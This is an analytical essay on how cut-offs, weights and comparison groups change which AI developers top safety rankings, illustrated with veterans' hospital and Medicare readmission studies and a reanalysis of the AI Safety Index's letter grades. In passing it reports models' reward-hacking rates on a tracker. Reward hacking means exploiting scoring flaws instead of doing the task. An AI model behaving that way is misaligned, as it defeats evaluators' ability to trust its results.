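# How cut-offs and comparison groups change which AI developers rank highest on safety

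## How a ranking is made, and which choices can change who comes first

Several organisations rank artificial intelligence (AI) developers, or their models, by safety. Some grade the companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, gave seven outside experts evidence about nine companies. The experts graded each company in six areas, and in July 2026 their averaged grades put Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, first. Its grade was a C+, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Other organisations test the models. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) announced a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with rules for scoring them. On the same day, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on refusing harmful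 requests while still answering harmless ones.

A developer's first place in a safety ranking means less if an equally defensible rule would have put another developer first. Here, a rule is defensible if a competent evaluator could justify it before seeing who wins under it. There are usually many such rules, and a ranking body has to pick one.

### From a raw result to a first place

Ranking AI developers on safety takes several steps, each of which requires a decision. Suppose an evaluator asks a chatbot for help with a crime. The chatbot's answer is the raw result. A judge, either a person or another AI model, gives the answer a severity score, and a rule turns that score into a pass or a failure. The share of failures across all the tests is an indicator. The evaluator may combine several indicators into one score per developer, sort the scores, and name the first developer, or the first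 three, as top performers.

The first choice that can change a ranking is which test to use. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared twelve models on four benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The four rankings barely agreed. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.10, no better than shuffled lists would give. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest models on AgentHarm, with unsafe scores of 0.04 and 0.06, but both scored 1.00, the worst possible result, on AgentDojo, which measures how often targeted attacks succeed. Because the sample was small, the low W is better read as a lack of evidence for agreement than as proof that the four tests measure unrelated things. Still, an evaluator who used only one of these benchmarks could have justified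 choosing any of the four.

Test settings can also change a ranking, even within a single benchmark. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, ran three small open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) through five benchmarks and varied only the wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples in it, the way the model picks its words, and the scoring method. On every benchmark, changing these settings could reverse which of two models did better. On XSTest, a test of exaggerated refusal, all six possible orders of the three models appeared among 48 combinations of settings. The paper limits its claim to these three models, which are similar in size and were run on consumer hardware.

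Li and colleagues also measure how much the order of two models depends on the choice among defensible rules. They count the settings under which each model does better, then divide the smaller count by the total number of settings. If 12 of 48 settings favour the model that wins less often, the result is 0.25. Zero means that no admitted setting reverses the order, and 0.5 is the maximum. The measure is only as good as the evaluator's list of admitted settings, and with only two or four settings, a single reversal is enough to make it high.

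A developer's rank also depends on how its models' results are combined. Suppose one developer has two models, with failure rates of 1% and 9%, and a rival has one model at 4%. The first developer ranks higher if judged by its best model, but lower if judged by its average of 5%. The way evaluators access the models can also affect the ranking. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' own services but runs open-weight models locally, without safety classification systems, because it wants to simulate a motivated attacker. That is reasonable, but an evaluator more concerned with ordinary customers of a hosted open model could reasonably leave the filters on.

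A composite index, which combines many indicators into one score, requires more decisions. Such indices have long been used to rank countries, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* gives technical guidelines for those rankings. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) listed stages that require judgement: selecting indicators, choosing a model, setting weights and treating missing values. Missing values matter in ranking AI companies because some companies don't respond to surveys. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, according to NDTV. An index-maker can treat a missing response as a failure, as an average answer or as no information.

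Even a plain average uses weights, because it counts every indicator equally. Weights may also not have the effect the index-maker expects. *Ratings and Rankings* compares the importance that index-makers claim for each indicator with the indicator's actual influence on the final score. The two often differ because indicators correlate with one another, and in most of the indices the paper examines, no set of non-negative weights would have given the indicators their stated importance.

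### Cut-offs

A measure threshold is the value at which a single result counts as a failure. ODCV-Bench, one of the four agent benchmarks above, officially counts a run as misaligned only when its median severity score is above 3. Scores of 1 and 2 are included in a separate summary of severity but don't affect the headline rate. A developer whose models misbehave often but mildly does well under this rule, but would not if every instance of misbehavior counted.

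A grade boundary is the score at which one published grade turns into the next. Moving it can separate two developers who shared a grade, or merge two who did not, but it cannot by itself rank a lower score above a higher one. Averaging grades across several areas can reverse the order. Suppose an A (4 points) starts at 90 and a B (3 points) at 80. A developer that scores 89 in both of two areas has a higher average score than one that scores 91 and 80 (89 against 85.5), but a lower grade average (3.0 against 3.5).

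A selection cut-off determines how many of those ranked count as top performers. Gray Swan's launch announcement named five models from Anthropic and OpenAI as having the lowest rates of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Naming only the model with the lowest rate would have recognised one developer instead of two. The announcement grouped the five together although the highest rate, 9.5%, was more than thirteen times the lowest, 0.7%.

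### Comparisons

Absolute scoring compares each developer with a fixed standard, while relative scoring compares it with the other developers on the list. Adding a third developer can change how two others rank against each other under relative scoring, but not under absolute scoring.

Take two developers, E and F, and two indicators on which higher is better, with weights of 40% and 60%. E scores 80 and 50, F scores 60 and 65. The weighted averages are 62 for E and 63 for F, so F leads, whoever else is in the pool. Many composite indexes first rescale each indicator so that the worst entrant gets 0 and the best gets 1. With only E and F in the pool, E then has 0.40 and F has 0.60. Now G enters, with 60 and 5. On the second indicator the range now runs from 5 to 65, which lifts E from 0 to 0.75, and E's total becomes 0.85 while F stays at 0.60. G comes last and has handed E the lead. (The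 mean win rate, the average share of rivals that an entrant beats across tasks, also depends on who the rivals are.)

Two comparison choices are the pool, meaning the full set of entrants, and the peer group, meaning the similar organisations against which a developer is judged. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that open-weight models fared worst on Gray Swan's tracker, so an open-weight developer might rank low in the whole pool but first among open-weight developers.

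An evaluator can also compare developers against a reference system, which is a named model or set of models. If the reference fails 5% of tests, a developer whose model fails 4% does better than the reference, and one whose model fails 6% does worse. If the reference instead fails 3%, both developers do worse than it, though the first still ranks above the second.

### A worked example

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, have models that each face 1,000 tests, and a judge scores every failure for severity. If failures of severity 1 and above count, A fails 40 tests and B fails 60, so A ranks first. If only failures of severity 3 and above count, A fails 30 and B fails 10, so B ranks first on the same set of answers.

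The threshold hides the different mixes of minor and grave failures. A has 10 minor failures and 30 grave ones, while B has 50 minor and 10 grave. Suppose a grave failure counts *w* times as much as a minor one. A's total is then 10 + 30*w* and B's is 50 + 10*w*, and the two are equal at *w* = 2. Anyone who thinks a grave failure is more than twice as bad as a minor one should therefore prefer B. The lower threshold sets *w* at 1, and the higher threshold gives minor failures no weight at all. I suspect few evaluators would endorse either weighting if asked directly.

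Next, keep the lower threshold and judge each developer against its peers. Wilson, Tseng and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of outliers and positive deviants for healthcare improvement*, compared American veterans' hospitals by means of an outlier value:

(*x* − *np*) / √(*np*(1 − *p*))

Here *x* is the number of failures, *n* the number of tests and *p* the failure rate of the comparison group. The numerator is the number of failures observed minus the number expected at rate *p*. The denominator is the spread that chance alone would produce at that rate. A negative value means fewer failures than expected.

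Suppose A's peers fail 8% of tests and B's peers fail 15%. A's expected number of failures is 80, with a spread of about 8.6, so its outlier value is (40 − 80)/8.6, or about −4.7. B's expected number is 150, with a spread of about 11.3, so its outlier value is (60 − 150)/11.3, or about −8.0. B now looks better than A, although it still fails more tests (60 versus 40).

| Rule | A | B | Better placed |
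|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of severity 1 and above | 40 | 60 | A |
| Failures of severity 3 and above | 30 | 10 | B |
| Severity 1 and above, outlier value against own peers | −4.7 | −8.0 | B |

B leads in the last row because the two developers are compared with different peer groups. Against a common peer rate of 10%, A would score about −6.3 and B about −4.2, so A would lead again. The number of tests also matters. If A had faced 4,000 tests and failed the same 4% of them, its value against its own peers would double to about −9.3, putting A ahead of B with no change in how its models behave. The right comparison depends on the purpose. A buyer exposed to the failures cares about the failure rates themselves, 4% against 6%. Someone looking for a positive deviant, an organisation that does far better than peers with similar resources, has good reason to study B.

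### Measuring how far two orders differ

The simplest way to compare two versions of a ranking is to measure their overlap, the share of top performers they have in common. If one rule puts A, B and C in the top three and another puts A, B and D there, the overlap is 2/3.

Spearman's rho compares two complete rankings. It equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is each entrant's change of rank and *n* is the number of entrants. If the first two of four developers swap places, the squared changes add up to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Kendall's tau counts the pairs of entrants that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. The same swap leaves five of six pairs in agreement, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, about 0.67. Both measures run from −1 to 1. *Top-Rank-Focused Adaptive Vote Collection for the Evaluation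 of Domain-Specific Semantic Models* (2020) sets out a general formula of Kendall's that contains both. In that formula, rho uses the size of the gap in rank between two entrants, while tau uses only its direction.

Neither rho nor tau gives extra weight to first place, a weakness that *Sequential rank agreement methods for comparison of ranked lists* (2015) points out. If the leader in a list of twenty developers falls to fifth and the next four each move up one place, rho is still 0.985 and tau 0.96. Calling the ranking "98% stable" would be roughly true of the list but useless to anyone who wanted to know the winner. The same change would affect the scores even less in a longer list, because more pairs of developers would keep their order.

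Conversely, the top model can stay first even when the order below it changes. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how models understand and respond to risk in embodied AI, rescored five models' answers with different AI judges. On one of its two tracks, replacing GPT-5 with Gemini-3.7-Flash as the judge moved the second-placed model to fourth, but Claude Opus 5.5 stayed first. Calculated from the published scores, rho between the two rankings is 0.7 and tau is 0.6, both far below the figures for the list of twenty.

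Top-k overlap deals with this by considering only which items are in the top set. *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (2012) notes that this introduces a sharp cut-off and ignores order above and below it. Rank-biased overlap is a compromise that averages the overlap at every depth of the list, giving more weight to the early depths. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) recommends it over tau where the top matters most. However, the user has to choose how steeply the weight falls, and that choice is also arbitrary.

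Changing the weights cannot reverse the order of two developers if one dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. If a third developer, C, has 5 minor failures and 8 grave ones, it dominates both A (10 and 30) and B (50 and 10), so no positive weights can put either of them ahead of C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so their order depends on the weights. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank robustness of composite indices*, extended the idea to cases where people disagree about weights only within limits. A comparison is then robust if no set of weights within those limits reverses it. If everyone agrees that a grave failure is between three and ten times as bad as a minor one, B's lead over A is robust, even though B does not dominate A. Using data from the Human Development Index, which measures countries' living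 standards, they found that some comparisons held under any weights and others were quite fragile.

### When the order survives

Many rankings change little when the rule changes. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) raised the threshold for detecting risky behaviour from 0.1 to 0.5 and found that the safest and least safe models stayed the same throughout. Rho between any two thresholds stayed above 0.95 across the eleven models. The ranking was probably stable because detection rates fell smoothly for every model as the threshold rose. Changing a threshold reverses the order of developers when they differ in their mix of minor and grave failures, as A and B do, but does so much less often when detection rates fall together for all of them.

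*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave an AI judge twelve differently worded sets of instructions and ranked six models under each. The rankings were similar, with a mean tau of 0.89 (1 means an identical order). The positions of the safest and least safe models were stable, and most swaps were among the models in the middle.

Even when the ranking stays the same, the scoring rule can change whether a model passes a fixed limit. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a benchmark for risks specific to Korean culture, used two AI judges. On one part of the test, attacks succeeded 30.9% of the time on average if only one judge had to flag the response, and 13.8% if both did. The models ranked in the same order for safety under both rules, but a regulator with a fixed limit of 20% would have failed the average model under the first rule and passed it under the second.

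First place did not change when these studies varied how strictly a given test was scored or who scored it. But the rankings no longer agreed in the comparison of four agent benchmarks, which varied the test itself. These are only a handful of studies, but they suggest that what a ranking measures deserves the closest scrutiny.

### Contested measures and sampling error

*Research in action*, a guide to learning from the best health-care organisations, makes concrete and widely endorsed performance measures a condition for identifying them. This condition is easier to meet for hospitals than for AI safety, which has few such measures, partly because people disagree about what counts as harm. Scale AI, a company that runs a public leaderboard of models, acknowledges that definitions of harm are likely to differ between companies and platforms. Artificial Analysis avoids the problem by starting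 with harms that almost everyone condemns and leaving out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the correct response is a matter of judgement. A developer can therefore top its index without having been tested on those three subjects.

People who agree on the harms may still weigh them differently. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) first ranked medical answers by clinicians' preferences, using the Bradley-Terry model, which turns head-to-head results into strength scores. It then overrode the preference whenever clinicians had flagged an answer as unsafe or inaccurate. This moved several cautious models up the ranking and persuasive but clinically weaker ones down.

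Evaluators also disagree about whether to judge documents or behaviour. The Future of Life Institute's experts read company publications and survey answers alongside benchmark results, whereas Gray Swan tests what models do. A developer can write an excellent safety policy and release a model that fails the tests, or the reverse. Mistral, which came last in the institute's index, told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) rejects the "safe" label for Anthropic, which came first in that index, because the company is trying to build AI that improves itself, an objection that better refusal rates would not answer.

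Sampling error is a different problem. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists prompt sampling, mistakes by the evaluator model, and variation in a system's answers to the same prompt among its sources of uncertainty. Using more prompts reduces the error from prompt sampling, and repeated runs reduce the error from varying answers. Statisticians can express the remaining error as a rank confidence set, the range of ranks an entrant could hold given that error.

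Measuring failure rates more precisely would not settle a dispute about which ranking rule to use. In the example of A and B, the gap is about 2.1 standard errors at the lower threshold and about 3.2 at the higher one, if the two sets of results are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either. With 100,000 tests each and the same failure rates, both gaps would be beyond doubt, but the two thresholds would still favour different developers. The evaluator would still have to decide how many minor failures are as bad as a grave one.

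## Veterans' hospitals: a study that varied both the threshold and the comparison group

Health services look for their best performers because a hospital that already does well may be doing something the others could copy. Baxter and Lawton, in *The Positive Deviance Approach*, trace this approach, called positive deviance, to public health work in the 1960s. Researchers picked out families whose young children were in the top quarter for height and weight in a population where most were undernourished, then studied how those families found, stored and prepared food. In Vietnam in the 1990s, the charity Save the Children noticed that some families fed small children shrimps from the paddy fields, which was unusual there. The charity taught the families' neighbours this and other habits, such as hygienic cooking, and severe malnutrition among children under three fell by 74%.

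The original method required the successful families to have resources similar to everyone else's, because a poor neighbour can start using shrimps from a nearby field but can't copy a higher income. Hospitals also need to be compared with similar hospitals because, as Baxter and Lawton warn, some apparent high performers have easier patients or more money. But Wilson and colleagues cite a study of heart-attack survival that chose hospitals differing in patient volume, teaching status and patients' wealth. This approach has an advantage too, since a practice that works in very different hospitals is more likely to work in another one.

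In a well-known study, American researchers examined how some hospitals reopened a heart-attack patient's blocked artery within 90 minutes of arrival, when fewer than half of patients nationally were treated that fast. They found 35 hospitals whose median time over their last 50 cases was within 90 minutes, ranked them by improvement over four years, and visited the 11 that had improved most. They then surveyed 365 hospitals and identified six practices that predicted faster treatment, such as letting emergency doctors, instead of cardiologists, activate the catheterisation laboratory. The survey also helped check the choice of the 11 hospitals, because if they had been chosen poorly, the practices noted there would probably not have predicted speed among hundreds of others.

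Baxter and Lawton note that projects closer to the method's community origins rarely run such a test. Those projects depend heavily on having found true positive deviants, and *The use of positive deviance approach to improve health service delivery* makes the same point about the whole field. Few measures are good enough to identify them. In *Identifying positive deviants in healthcare quality and safety*, O'Hara, Grasic and colleagues (2018) set twelve criteria for such measures, including enough variation between hospitals, a definition that stays the same over time, and clarity about whether a higher value is always better. Of 49 indicators of English hospital care, 12 met all the criteria.

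### The design

Wilson and colleagues tested how much a list of top performers depends on the rule for choosing them, using data on the overtreatment of diabetes. Doctors usually try to lower a diabetic patient's blood sugar, but in frail patients they can push it dangerously low. The data covered 135 facilities of the Veterans Health Administration, the US public health system for military veterans, for fiscal years 2009 to 2013. Patients counted as at risk if they took insulin or a sulfonylurea, drugs that relatively often cause low blood sugar, and were also at least 75 years old or had chronic kidney disease, cognitive impairment or dementia.

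The study measured the share of these patients whose last HbA1c reading of the year fell below a threshold. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. The main threshold was 6.5%, and the researchers repeated the analysis at 6% and 7%. There is a case for each threshold. A reading below 6% means extremely intensive treatment, which patients like these should almost never receive. A reading below 7% might suit some of them, and a common quality measure counts it as a success in patients under 65.

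The researchers compared each facility with three groups in turn: all facilities, those in the same region, and those at the same level of complexity. Each of the 21 regions had three to ten facilities. Each of the five complexity levels, which were based on size and range of services, had 18 to 32. They calculated the outlier value described in the previous section for every combination of year, threshold and comparison group, and took the lowest tenth as top performers. A facility counted as a consistent high performer if it stayed in that tenth for all five years under more than one combination of threshold and comparison group.

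They also tried a different method, based on a linear mixed-effects model. This is a regression that here gives each region its own baseline. For facility *j* in region *i*, the model is:

overtreatment rate = *β*₀ + *α*ᵢ + *β*₁ × complexity + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *β*₀ is the overall baseline, *α*ᵢ is the region's difference from that baseline, and *β*₁ is the effect of complexity. The residual, *ε*ᵢⱼ, is the part of the facility's rate that neither region nor complexity accounts for, so a negative residual means less overtreatment than the model predicts. The researchers fitted the model separately for each year and threshold, put the residuals on a common scale, and averaged them over the five years. A facility qualified if its average was in the lowest tenth at all three thresholds.

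### How the best tenth changed

The best tenth held 14 facilities at each threshold. When each facility was compared with all the others using the 2009 data, only four of the 14 (29%) were in the best tenth at all three thresholds, according to the paper's text. The figure's legend gives seven. The text is probably right, because the numbers printed in the figure's overlapping circles add up to 14 per threshold only if the centre holds four. If so, the three pairs of thresholds share nine, eight and five facilities, and 24 different facilities are in the best tenth at one or more thresholds (calculated from the printed numbers).

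Four facilities on all three lists is still far more than chance would give. If the lists were unrelated, the expected number would be about 0.15, again by calculation. The lists overlap because every patient below 6% is also below 6.5% and 7%. But a facility can have almost nobody below 6% and many patients between 6% and 7%, so it looks excellent at the lowest threshold and poor at the highest.

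Top performers also changed from year to year. At the 6.5% threshold, with each facility compared with all the others, 14 facilities were in the best tenth in 2009. Seven of them returned to it in at least two of the next four years. Only one stayed there for all five years, though three more stayed in the best fifth. By 2013, the 14 had spread across the whole range of performance. The correlation between facilities' outlier values in 2009 and 2010 was 0.66, but between 2009 and 2013 it was only 0.35. Some of the 2009 leaders may have had a lucky year, and others may really have changed. The correlations alone can't separate luck from real change, but either way a single year's list is weak evidence of lasting quality.

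The two statistical methods also produced different lists. Seven facilities were consistent high performers by their residuals and three by their outlier values, with two on both lists, for a total of eight. The outlier values account for how many at-risk patients a facility has, and the researchers required a facility to be in the best tenth every year. The residual method gives every facility's rate equal weight and averages over time, so one mediocre year need not disqualify a facility that did very well in the other four. A hospital administrator could defend either rule, but the choice would change which hospitals researchers were sent to study.

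### Why the comparison group mattered little here

Changing the comparison group had much less effect. Wilson and colleagues report that a facility's complexity did not significantly predict overtreatment. They fitted 15 models, one for each year and threshold, and only one gave a p-value below 0.05 for complexity, about what chance would produce. They suggest that complexity matters little because every facility offers primary care, and primary care providers manage most patients with diabetes, even at facilities that have a diabetes specialist.

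The finding is less secure for regions. According to the paper, differences between regions consistently exceeded differences within them. If so, comparing facilities within their regions should have changed the results considerably, since a facility in a region with little overtreatment would look excellent nationally but ordinary beside its neighbours. The relevant table lists variation within regions as 10% to 31% of the total. The label may be reversed, because a 10% to 31% share *between* regions would fit the reported lack of effect much better. The captions of the paper's two tables do not match their contents, so another mistake would not be surprising. The paper also does not report how many top performers keep their places when the comparison group changes.

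### The balancing measure

A facility can reduce overtreatment by treating everyone less. To detect this, Wilson and colleagues also measured undertreatment, the share of patients with an HbA1c above 9%. This was a balancing measure, which shows whether a good result on one measure came with a worse result on another. Doctors set targets that usually range from below 7% to below 9%, depending on the patient, so a reading above 9% misses even the most lenient of these.

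The eight consistent high performers generally had more undertreatment among at-risk patients than the system's average. Across all facilities, the correlation between overtreatment and undertreatment ranged from −0.5 to −0.3 at the 6.5% and 7% thresholds. At 6% it was weaker, from −0.2 to −0.1, and not statistically significant. Both measures come from the same blood test, which explains much of the pattern. If a facility's patients all have somewhat higher blood sugar than patients elsewhere, fewer will fall below 6.5% and more will exceed 9%, even if the staff have paid no special attention to frail patients.

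An observer who saw only the overtreatment figures might therefore have copied a bad practice. One of the eight facilities, however, had an undertreatment rate that was average among at-risk patients and below average among other patients with diabetes. That facility is the best candidate for a positive deviant, but the overtreatment ranking alone would not have singled it out. Undertreatment serves as a balancing measure here, as refusal of harmless requests can for AI models. The undertreatment measure also depends on a threshold, and the study used only one, so it is unknown whether the same facility would have passed at 8.5% or 10%.

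### Readmission penalties, where the peer group did matter

Peer grouping has a larger effect on how hospitals are judged for readmissions. Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays hospitals up to 3% less if their patients return within 30 days more often than expected. For each of six conditions, it divides a hospital's predicted readmissions by the number expected for its mix of patients. Until the 2018 financial year, a ratio above 1.0 for any condition could lead to a penalty. But the adjustment for patient mix left out poverty, and patients without support at home or decent housing may return to hospital however good their care was.

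Since 2019, Medicare has sorted hospitals into five peer groups by the share of stays by patients who also qualify for full benefits under Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Each hospital's ratio must now beat the median of its group instead of 1.0. In *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method With the Reclassification of Penalty*, McCarthy, Vaduganathan and colleagues (2019) applied both rules to the same data on four of the six conditions from July 2014 to June 2017.

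| Hospitals | Penalised under the old rule | Penalised under the peer-group rule |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,173 | 79.1% | 75.0% |
| The 634 with the most low-income patients | 91.6% | 77.6% |
| The other 2,539 | 75.9% | 74.4% |

The new rule lifted the penalty from 217 hospitals and imposed one on 89 others, together just under 10% of the total. As expected, the changes were concentrated among hospitals with many poor patients. In *Three-Year Impact Of Stratification In The Medicare Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, Shashikumar, Waken and colleagues (2022) found that penalties at the hospitals with the largest share of these patients fell by an average of only 0.09 percentage points, and called the reform a modest step toward equity.

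The reform changed both the threshold and the comparison group, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Penalties for heart-attack readmissions fell even among the 2,539 hospitals with fewer poor patients, which would not obviously happen if the reform had only shifted penalties between hospitals with richer and poorer patients.

A simulation of another Medicare programme, which penalises the worst quarter of hospitals on safety events, comes closer to isolating the effect of the comparison group. Shashikumar, Waken and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Stratification by Proportion of Patients Dually Enrolled in Medicare*, estimated the effect of penalising the worst quarter within each of five peer groups instead. The share of safety-net hospitals (those serving many poor patients) with a penalty would fall from 33.6% to 24.8%, and their total penalties would fall from $111 million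 to $79 million. Some of this drop is built into the method, because when a quarter of each group is penalised, no group's rate can be much above 25%, whatever the quality of its care.

Supporters and critics of peer groups disagree about why safety-net hospitals do worse. Their patients may be sicker in ways the records miss, in which case the old comparison was unfair and the new one corrects it. But if their care is worse, the new comparison hides that from the patients who most need to know. The change in penalties is compatible with either explanation.

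The trait that defines the groups is also a choice. Washington University in St. Louis reported that differences in state Medicaid enrolment explained much of the shift in penalties between states. Penalties fell most in California, which enrols people generously, and rose most in Florida and South Dakota, which enrol fewer of their poor residents. A hospital's peer group therefore depends on its state's Medicaid rules as well as its patients' poverty.

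Peer groups also don't correct other distortions. Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman (2026), in *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration*, studied the effect of private plans within Medicare. Only patients in traditional Medicare count towards the penalty. Private plans attract healthier people, so where they are popular, the patients left in traditional Medicare are sicker than their records suggest. Correcting for this would move an estimated $284 million in penalties a year without peer groups and $297 million with them. Grouping hospitals by their share of low-income patients had not helped, because that share is only modestly correlated with the popularity of private plans. The estimates assume that the private plans' share of Medicare patients is a good proxy for unrecorded illness.

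### From hospitals to a dozen AI developers

The choice of peer group made little difference to diabetes care because complexity had little to do with overtreatment. It mattered for readmissions because patients' poverty affects readmission rates. An evaluator of AI developers could test whether safety results differ between the proposed groups. If large and small developers had similar failure rates, grouping them by size would change little. Grouping them by openness seems more likely to matter, as with readmissions, because open-weight models fared worst on Gray Swan's tracker.

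The argument for readmission peer groups also requires that the trait separating the groups be largely outside the hospital's control. A hospital in a poor district can't do much about its patients' incomes, but a developer decides whether to release its model's weights. Comparing open-weight developers only with each other would treat the effects of that decision as if they were outside the developer's control. The comparison would still be useful to someone who wants to know what one open-weight developer could learn from another, which is the original purpose of positive deviance.

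Peer groups among a dozen developers would also be tiny. Medicare's peer groups have more than 600 hospitals each, so one hospital barely affects its group's median. In a group of three developers, each contributes a third of the average it is compared with. If one fails 4% of tests and the other two fail 10%, the group's rate is 8%, and the best developer appears 4 points better than its group although it is 6 points better than its rivals. Among twelve developers, with the other eleven at 10%, the group's rate would be 9.5% and the gap would be 5.5 points. Some of the veterans' regions had only three facilities, which may help to explain why regional outlier values were less stable over time. At the 6.5% threshold, the correlation between 2009 and 2013 values was 0.25 for regional comparisons and 0.35 when the comparison included every facility.

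The threshold could matter less or more among developers than among hospitals. With 135 facilities, many are close to the edge of the best tenth, and a small change in the measure can move several across it. If twelve developers covered the same range of failure rates, the average gap between developers next to each other in the ranking would be about twelve times as wide, so a bigger change would be needed to swap them. But the best tenth of twelve is a single developer, so one swap at the top would replace the entire list.

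The finding on persistence is the hardest of the veterans' hospital results to apply to AI developers. Wilson and colleagues had five annual measurements from the same blood test at the same facilities. AI developers replace their models often, and evaluators revise their benchmarks, so a change in a developer's rank may reflect a new model, a new test or both. O'Hara and colleagues would rule out a measure whose definition kept changing. To learn how many of this year's safest developers stay at the top, an evaluator would have to run at least one unchanged test on each developer's successive models and keep that test out of the models' training data.

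## The AI Safety Index: letter grades, domain weights and the choice of companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies, compared with 135 facilities in the study of veterans' hospitals. That study relied on a single blood test, while the index relies mostly on documents, which seven reviewers turn into letter grades. The institute publishes each company's overall score to two decimal places and its letter grade in every domain. Outsiders can use these results to test how much the ranking depends on the grade cut-offs, the domain weights and the choice of companies, though some tests can only give a range.

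### From documents to a score

The index has 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers how companies test their models for dangerous capabilities.
- Current Harms (9) combines results on safety benchmarks with matters such as privacy and reported incidents.
- Safety Frameworks (4) covers companies' published plans for managing severe risks.
- Existential Safety (4) asks how they would control future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
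- Governance & Accountability (4) is mainly about company structure and whistleblowing.
- Information Sharing (10) runs from the disclosure of system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model, to lobbying on safety laws.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and from a 35-question survey, which five companies returned. Returning the survey can help a company because the answers fill gaps in the evidence and because taking part is itself one of the Information Sharing indicators. None of the three companies with a failing grade returned it.

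Each reviewer graded only the domains close to their expertise. For each of these domains, the reviewer read the evidence and gave every company one letter grade on a scale meant to describe absolute standards. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could give the most weight to benchmark results and another to lawsuits. The institute then converted the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3 and so on down to D- at 0.7 and F at 0. A company's domain score is the average of the reviewers' numbers, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

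This procedure implicitly weights both indicators and reviewers. Every domain counts for a sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators or ten. If reviewers treated all the indicators in a domain alike, one Safety Frameworks indicator would therefore count two and a half times as much as one from Information Sharing. A reviewer's grade for a domain also counts for more when fewer colleagues grade that domain. It determines an eighteenth of a company's overall score if there are three graders, but only a forty-second if there are seven.

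The table shows the results alongside the scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The "nearest letter" column is recalculated from the published scores.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest letter | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | 2.67 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | 2.31 (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | 2.08 (C) |
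| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | 1.10 (D) |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | 1.12 (D) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | 0.98 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | 1.17 (D) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | 1.02 (D) |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | not included |

The score gaps between adjacent companies vary widely, so a small change in scores is much more likely to alter the selection at some cut-offs than at others. The widest gap falls just below the top three, where Google DeepMind leads Meta by 0.69 points. The narrowest falls just below the top five, where Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01.

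### Where one grade ends and the next begins

The institute doesn't explain how it converts an average such as 2.66 back into a letter. The published letters are consistent with rounding down, so that a company gets the highest grade whose value its average reaches. Anthropic's 2.66 is above 2.3 (C+) but just below 2.7 (B-), so it gets a C+. The same rule fits all eight grades in the winter edition and all seven in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), where Anthropic averaged 2.64 and also got a C+.

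Rounding to the nearest letter would change six of the nine grades in the latest edition. Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. The order would stay the same, but the number of failing companies would drop from three to one, with Mistral missing a D- by 0.02. One of the institute's key findings is that inadequate safety is a global problem, because one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed. If grades were rounded to the nearest letter, only Mistral, the European company, would fail.

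Rounding down makes sense if a grade is a standard that a company must meet in full, while rounding to the nearest letter makes sense if the grade should describe what the reviewers thought. If six reviewers give a company a C+ and a seventh gives it a C, the average is 2.26. Rounding down makes that a C, although six of the seven reviewers chose C+.

The gap between F and D- is also much larger than the others. F is 0 and D- is 0.7, while most neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart. With rounding down, a company whose reviewers split evenly between D and F therefore averages 0.5 and fails. The Future of Life Institute's web page for the index shows a coarser scale of whole letters, from A at 4.0 to F at 0. On that scale, rounding down would give Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each and fail five companies, while rounding to the nearest letter would give Anthropic a B and fail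 two. The same nine scores can therefore produce one, two, three or five failures.

A small change in score can change a company's grade. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, from 2.31 in the winter to 2.28 in the summer, which took it from just above the line for a C+ to just below it. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade remained a C. The institute's own text gives OpenAI a C+ for the summer in one sentence and a C in the table. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) accurately reported a C for both companies, but those grades don't show that OpenAI scored 0.27 higher than Google DeepMind and was 0.02 short of a C+.

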